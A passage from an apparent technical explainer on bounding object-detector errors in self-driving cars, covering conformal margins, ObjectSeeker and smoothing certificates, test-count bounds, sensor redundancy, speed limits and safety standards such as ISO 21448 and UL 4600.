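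Timans and colleagues count an object as detected only if a box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with it. If the only "person" box is on the photograph on the bus, the man at the kerb is left out of the calculation. The guarantee therefore covers slightly misplaced boxes but by definition excludes substitution, where the detector boxes the wrong object instead of the right one.

### Including the objects that the detector misses

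Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, include missed objects by also adjusting the confidence threshold. Their method first lowers the threshold until enough boxes remain. It then chooses a margin and a rule for how many labels each box gets. It limits an average loss, such as the share of a person's area that lies outside the box, by choosing the smallest setting λ for which

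(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here, Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on held-out image i, α is the target loss, and B is the largest possible loss, which stands in for the unknown loss on the new image. With 2,500 held-out images, a target of 5 per cent and B = 1, the average loss on the held-out images can be at most 4.96 per cent, so this precaution makes the limit only slightly stricter than the target.

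The margin depends on a threshold chosen with the same images. Andéol and colleagues solve this problem by calculating two thresholds. They apply the lower one, which keeps more boxes, to new images and use the higher one only to choose the margin and the labels. They prove that the expected loss then stays within the target without a second set of held-out images.

In tests on COCO, with 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for evaluation, the losses stayed at or very near the targets. The size of the boxes and label sets depended heavily on how the software matched true objects to predicted boxes. The table shows the results for DETR with a combined target of 10 per cent. An enlargement of 1.4 means that a box with unchanged proportions becomes 1.4 times as wide and high.

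| Matching rule | Average enlargement | Average labels per box, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| By position | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| By class | 15.2 | 1.04 |
| By both | 1.40 | 8.7 |

Matching by position gives tight boxes but barely narrows down the class, while matching by class narrows down the class but gives loose boxes. A compromise between the two leaves an average of nearly nine possible labels. That may be acceptable if the vehicle should react the same way to all of them, as it might to "pedestrian", "animal" and "cyclist". Raising the combined error target to 20 per cent reduced the box enlargement to 1.04 and the average number of labels to 0.9, since some sets were empty.

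The guarantee limits missed objects but not false boxes. At the 10 per cent target, DETR kept about 26 boxes per image, and each extra box is another possible distractor for the planner. Andéol and colleagues explain that they can't limit false boxes in the same way because precision can rise or fall as the threshold increases.

A box on the distractor can even satisfy the guarantee. Suppose the photograph is 20 pixels to the left of the man, both boxes are the same size, and the margin is 20 pixels. The enlarged box around the photograph contains the man. Because the method allows several objects to share one box, he counts as covered even though the detector responded only to the photograph. The car may keep clear of the area where he is, but it takes the distance and speed from the photograph.

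### How much coverage a shift can cost

The held-out images need to resemble the roads on which the car will drive, but they can differ from the training data. Timans and colleagues, for example, used detectors trained on COCO and calculated their margins on street images.

The total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any one event. Let P be the probability under the held-out conditions, Q the probability under the new ones, and d the distance between them. One possible event is that a box error exceeds the margin, so

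Q(error > margin) ≤ P(error > margin) + d

If the margin covers 95 per cent of pedestrians under the old conditions and d is 0.10, it covers at least 85 per cent under the new ones. The inequality holds for every margin, so it also holds for the average over sets of held-out images, which is what the conformal guarantee applies to.

In practice, d is hard to determine. If a new camera leaves a recognisable noise pattern in every image, the probability of that pattern rises from 0 to 1. The distance d is then 1 and the bound is useless, even though the detector may work as well as before. Comparing only the box errors gives a smaller distance, but the developer then needs hand-drawn boxes from the new conditions, and with enough of them could calculate a new margin instead. The correction that Lee and colleagues derive for PLUM has the same drawback.

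Coverage can be uneven even without a shift. If a fifth of the held-out pedestrians were photographed at night, a margin that covers every daytime pedestrian and 75 per cent of the night-time ones still reaches 95 per cent overall. A car that drives only at night would get 75 per cent. Calculating a separate margin for night solves this problem, and needs at least 19 night-time errors for 95 per cent coverage. But no method can guarantee the percentage for every image without further assumptions.

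### Certificates against patches

A robustness certificate covers every possible change of a certain kind to a specific image. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) certifies that an adversarial patch can't hide an object, whatever is printed on the patch.

ObjectSeeker divides the image with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines. For each line, it makes two copies of the image, each with one side of the line blacked out, and runs an ordinary detector on the original and all 120 copies. Unless the adversarial patch is too large, some copies hide it completely, so the attacker can't influence the boxes detected in them. If the detector still finds a person in one of these copies, that box enters the results whatever the patch looks like.

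The software then has to remove duplicates, which gives the attacker another opportunity. A patch could produce a false box in the original image that makes the man's box look redundant. ObjectSeeker deletes a box from a masked copy if more than 60 per cent of its area lies inside a box of the same class from the original. The proof allows for this by calculating how much of the person the remaining box must cover:

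guaranteed share = (0.6 × area of the masked copy's box − part of that box outside the person) / area of the person

If the box from the masked copy covers exactly the left half of the man, the guaranteed share is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent. If the box is the same size but three-fifths of it lies outside him, the result is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and he is not certified. An object is certified only if the calculation succeeds for every permitted patch position.

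The table gives the percentage of all objects that Xiang and colleagues could certify against a square patch covering 1 per cent of the image. "Far" means the patch is more than a tenth of the image's width or height away from the object.

| Detector and images | Found without a patch | Certified, patch far away | Certified, patch close | Certified, patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOR, PASCAL VOC | 80 | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
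| Swin, PASCAL VOC | 80 | 68.0 | 55.2 | 22.5 |
| YOLOR, COCO | 60 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
| Swin, COCO | 60 | 34.9 | 24.8 | 11.7 |

The protection lowers average precision on ordinary images by only about one percentage point. It is much stronger when the patch is not on the object, and in that case a larger patch makes little difference. Two patches of half the size are harder to defend against. In a test on 200 images with YOLOR, the certified share fell to 51.7 per cent for patches far from the object and 5.1 per cent for patches on it.

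Running the detector 121 times per image is a heavy computing load for a car. Xiang and colleagues estimate that eight graphics processors and other optimisations could reduce the time to 40 milliseconds per image on PASCAL VOC. They also suggest checking only some of the images, but then the certificate would not apply to the rest.

### Certificates against small changes

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Curry et al., 2020) bounds how far a box can move when someone changes the whole image slightly. The method makes 2,000 copies of the image with different random noise, filters out most of the noise, runs the detector on each copy and takes the median position of each box edge. A few badly wrong boxes hardly affect the median, though they could move an average a long way.

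Let σ be the strength of the noise and ε the largest permitted change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. After any permitted change, the median edge stays between two percentiles of the edge positions in the noisy copies of the unchanged image:

lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ)

upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, which gives the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. The bound is tighter when the predicted edge position varies less across the noisy copies.

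The limits on the four edges also give a lower limit on IoU. In the worst case, each edge is at one of its two limits, so the software can find the lower limit by checking only 2⁴ = 16 boxes. Suppose the man's true box is 40 pixels wide and each side edge can move 5 pixels either way, while the top and bottom stay fixed. The worst box is 5 pixels too narrow on each side and has an IoU of 30/40, or 0.75. If the side edges could move 10 pixels, the worst IoU would be 0.5, which fails the requirement of more than 0.5. The same calculation works for any method that provides an interval for each edge.

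In tests on COCO with YOLOv3, the method lowered average precision on unchanged images from 48.7 to 32.0. The certified average precision was only 4.2, and it was below 2 for two other detectors. An actual attack reduced the method's recall by only 1.1 per cent, so the detector is probably much more robust than the proof guarantees. The method also takes about 2,000 times as much computation as the ordinary detector.

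Part of the problem is that the software has to compare each object's box across all the noisy copies. If the detector misses an object in some copies, the boxes after it move up in the list, and the software compares the edges of different objects. Sorting the boxes by position and grouping them by position and class raised the certified score from 1.2 to 4.2.

The permitted change is also tiny. Spread evenly over a 416 × 416-pixel colour image, it alters each colour value by about an eighth of one brightness level out of 255. The attack by Jayasundara and colleagues changed values by up to 8 levels, and fog or a new poster changes them far more.

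### Does a certificate rule out substitution?

ObjectSeeker comes closest to bounding the error. Its proof allows any pixels inside the patch, so it covers an ordinary photograph that fits there. In an image of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, a square patch covering 1 per cent has sides of 144 pixels, large enough to hold a photograph 40 pixels wide and 100 high. If a man in the image has a certificate for that patch position, no picture there can make every "person" box on him disappear.

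However, Xiang and colleagues require only that some box of the right class overlap the object by any amount. Suppose the photograph is partly behind the man, and its box is offset 14 pixels to the side of his. It covers 26 of the 40 pixels of his width, or 65 per cent. ObjectSeeker then deletes the man's own box as a duplicate, and the photograph's box satisfies the certificate. The IoU between that box and the man is 26/54, or 0.48, so Liang and colleagues would count the same result as a substitution.

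A stricter version of ObjectSeeker requires an IoU of more than 0.5, which would rule out this case. It certifies about 50 per cent of objects in PASCAL VOC and 40 per cent in COCO, but only against patches far from the object. The certificate therefore does not cover a photograph right next to the man.

The certificate from Chiang and colleagues also keeps the box on its object, but only against the tiny changes it covers. Neither certificate prevents the detector from adding a second box on the photograph, and neither extends to the tracker or planner. A car can't check while driving whether either certificate covers the man, because the calculation requires his true box. The developer knows only what share of objects were certified in a test, and that share could be much lower at night.

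### How far testing can go

Instead of proving something about the detector, a developer can run many trials and count failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which this chance is only 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 trials and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 0.16 per cent, and the developer then needs about 4,700 trials to support a limit of 0.1 per cent. In the matched-scene example, no box moved to the blank panel in 380 daytime scenes, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.8 per cent.

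The calculation doesn't require knowing how the detector works, and it can cover any kind of failure, including a wrong track or an unnecessary stop. This makes it the most direct way to bound target confusion, provided the trials include suitable distractors. A test on roads without advertisements, for example, gives no information about how the car reacts to pictures of people on buses.

The trials also have to be independent. If 3,000 images consist of 30 nearly identical pictures from each of 100 scenes, they may support a limit no lower than 3 per cent. Limits for rare conditions are also higher, because fewer trials cover them. If 100 of 3,000 independent trials took place at night, the limit for night driving is about 3 per cent, whatever the overall result. After a software update, the limit may no longer hold, because the trials tested the old version.

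Even 0.1 per cent is a high failure rate for a large fleet. If each of the 3,871 cars that Waymo recalled in June 2026 met ten comparable situations a day, that rate would mean about 39 failures a day. Establishing a limit of one in a million would take three million trials without a failure. Simulation can supply that many, but the limit then applies to failures in simulation, and the developer still has to show that the simulator resembles the road.

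### Redundancy and shared causes

A second channel, such as a lidar check for obstacles, can reduce the number of trials needed to bound the error if it fails independently of the camera. Suppose each channel misses a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters, and the car reacts if either channel detects the person. If the failures are independent, both channels miss the pedestrian once in a million encounters.

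If 5 per cent of each channel's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, that cause occurs in 0.05 × 0.001 of encounters, or one in 20,000. Separate failures that coincide by chance add less than one in a million. Making each channel's separate failures ten times rarer would barely reduce the total, because the shared failures would remain.

The channels' failures can be correlated without a common defect. Suppose it is foggy in 1 per cent of encounters, and each channel fails in 5.05 per cent of foggy encounters but in only 0.05 per cent of the others. Each still fails once in 1,000 encounters overall. If the failures are independent within each kind of weather, both channels fail together about once in 39,000 encounters, almost always in fog. Distribution shift can therefore weaken a redundancy argument even if it affects each sensor separately.

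A developer can find out whether two detection channels fail together only by recording both in the same scenes, including scenes with a likely shared cause of failure, such as smoke or a pedestrian behind a parked van. Using different sensors makes shared failures less likely, but two networks trained on the same incorrect labels may still make the same mistake.

### Limiting what a wrong box can do

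A developer can also restrict where and how the car drives. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather, for which the developer has designed the car and argued that it is safe. Hodge and colleagues point out that safety guarantees may not hold outside this domain, so the car has to recognise when it has left.

Staying inside the domain is not enough. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A rare European sign is within its domain, but the detector may still fail on it because the training data contained too few examples. For target confusion, restricting the domain works best when a car or its operator can easily identify the conditions to avoid. Waymo could keep its cars away from freeways and planned roadworks, but a city taxi can hardly avoid every bus with a picture of a person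 on its side.

Limiting speed gives a bound that depends much less on the detector. With a reaction time t and a deceleration a, a car travelling at speed v needs a distance of

vt + v² / (2a)

to stop. Suppose a lidar reliably detects any person-sized obstacle within 20 metres, the reaction time is 0.5 seconds and the brakes achieve 7 m/s². The car can then stop for any stationary obstacle if it stays below about 49 km/h, whether the camera labels the object a person, a kangaroo or nothing at all. On a wet road with half the deceleration, the limit is about 37 km/h. The bound fails if the lidar misses the object, or if someone steps into the road only five metres ahead.

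If the car leaves its domain or a monitor raises an alarm, it can fall back to a safe stop, ideally at the side of the road and controlled by separate software. Suppose perception fails once in 1,000 encounters and the monitor catches 90 per cent of these failures in time. Then one encounter in 10,000 has a failure that does not trigger the fallback in time. The 90 per cent figure would have to come from tests on target confusion. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example in a freeway lane or in the way of a fire crew.

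### What the safety standards ask for

Three standards cover much of this work. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise without a fault because the system's design or performance is inadequate. It requires developers to identify the conditions that trigger these hazards, set criteria for acceptable risk, and show through analysis and testing that the remaining risk from known and unknown scenarios is low enough. ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, requires safety requirements for the AI component, suitable data, verification, an argument that the component is safe enough, and monitoring after release. UL 4600, for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence linked by a structured chain of arguments, and measurements in use that show whether its claims still hold. None of the three sets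 a maximum rate of wrong boxes or requires a mathematical certificate for the detector, so the developer has to choose and justify the limits.

### Certify perception or limit its consequences?

The case for certifying perception is that the methods already work with ordinary detectors and are improving. ObjectSeeker certified two to six times as many objects as the previous method. Conformal margins need no retraining and very little computation. Chiang and colleagues concede that their certified scores are far below what real applications require, but their test attack had only a weak effect, which suggests that better proofs could certify much more. A developer could also divide the task into narrower claims, such as detecting pedestrians within 30 metres on dry roads by day, and collect enough data for each.

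The opposing view is that these methods certify the wrong property. They compare the detector's boxes with hand-drawn ones, but no box shows whether the car should react to the object inside it. The guarantees also depend on assumptions about future roads that nobody can fully verify. On this view, the developer should accept that the detector will sometimes choose the wrong object and make sure the car is slow enough, or has enough independent information, to avoid harm.

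For target confusion, the case for limiting the consequences is currently stronger, because a speed limit based on lidar range still works when the camera's detector has put its box on a photograph instead of the real person. But this approach also depends on perception, since the lidar has to detect the obstacle and the car has to recognise that it has left the domain it was designed for. It is at least easier to certify that something solid is in the lane than to certify that the system has chosen the right person.

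The man at the kerb is harder to protect in this way because he isn't in the lane yet. The car has to either identify him as a person or slow down for every person-sized object near the road. The first option depends on the detector, and none of these methods has bounded its rate of substitution on ordinary streets. The second would make the car slow down for many signposts and bins.
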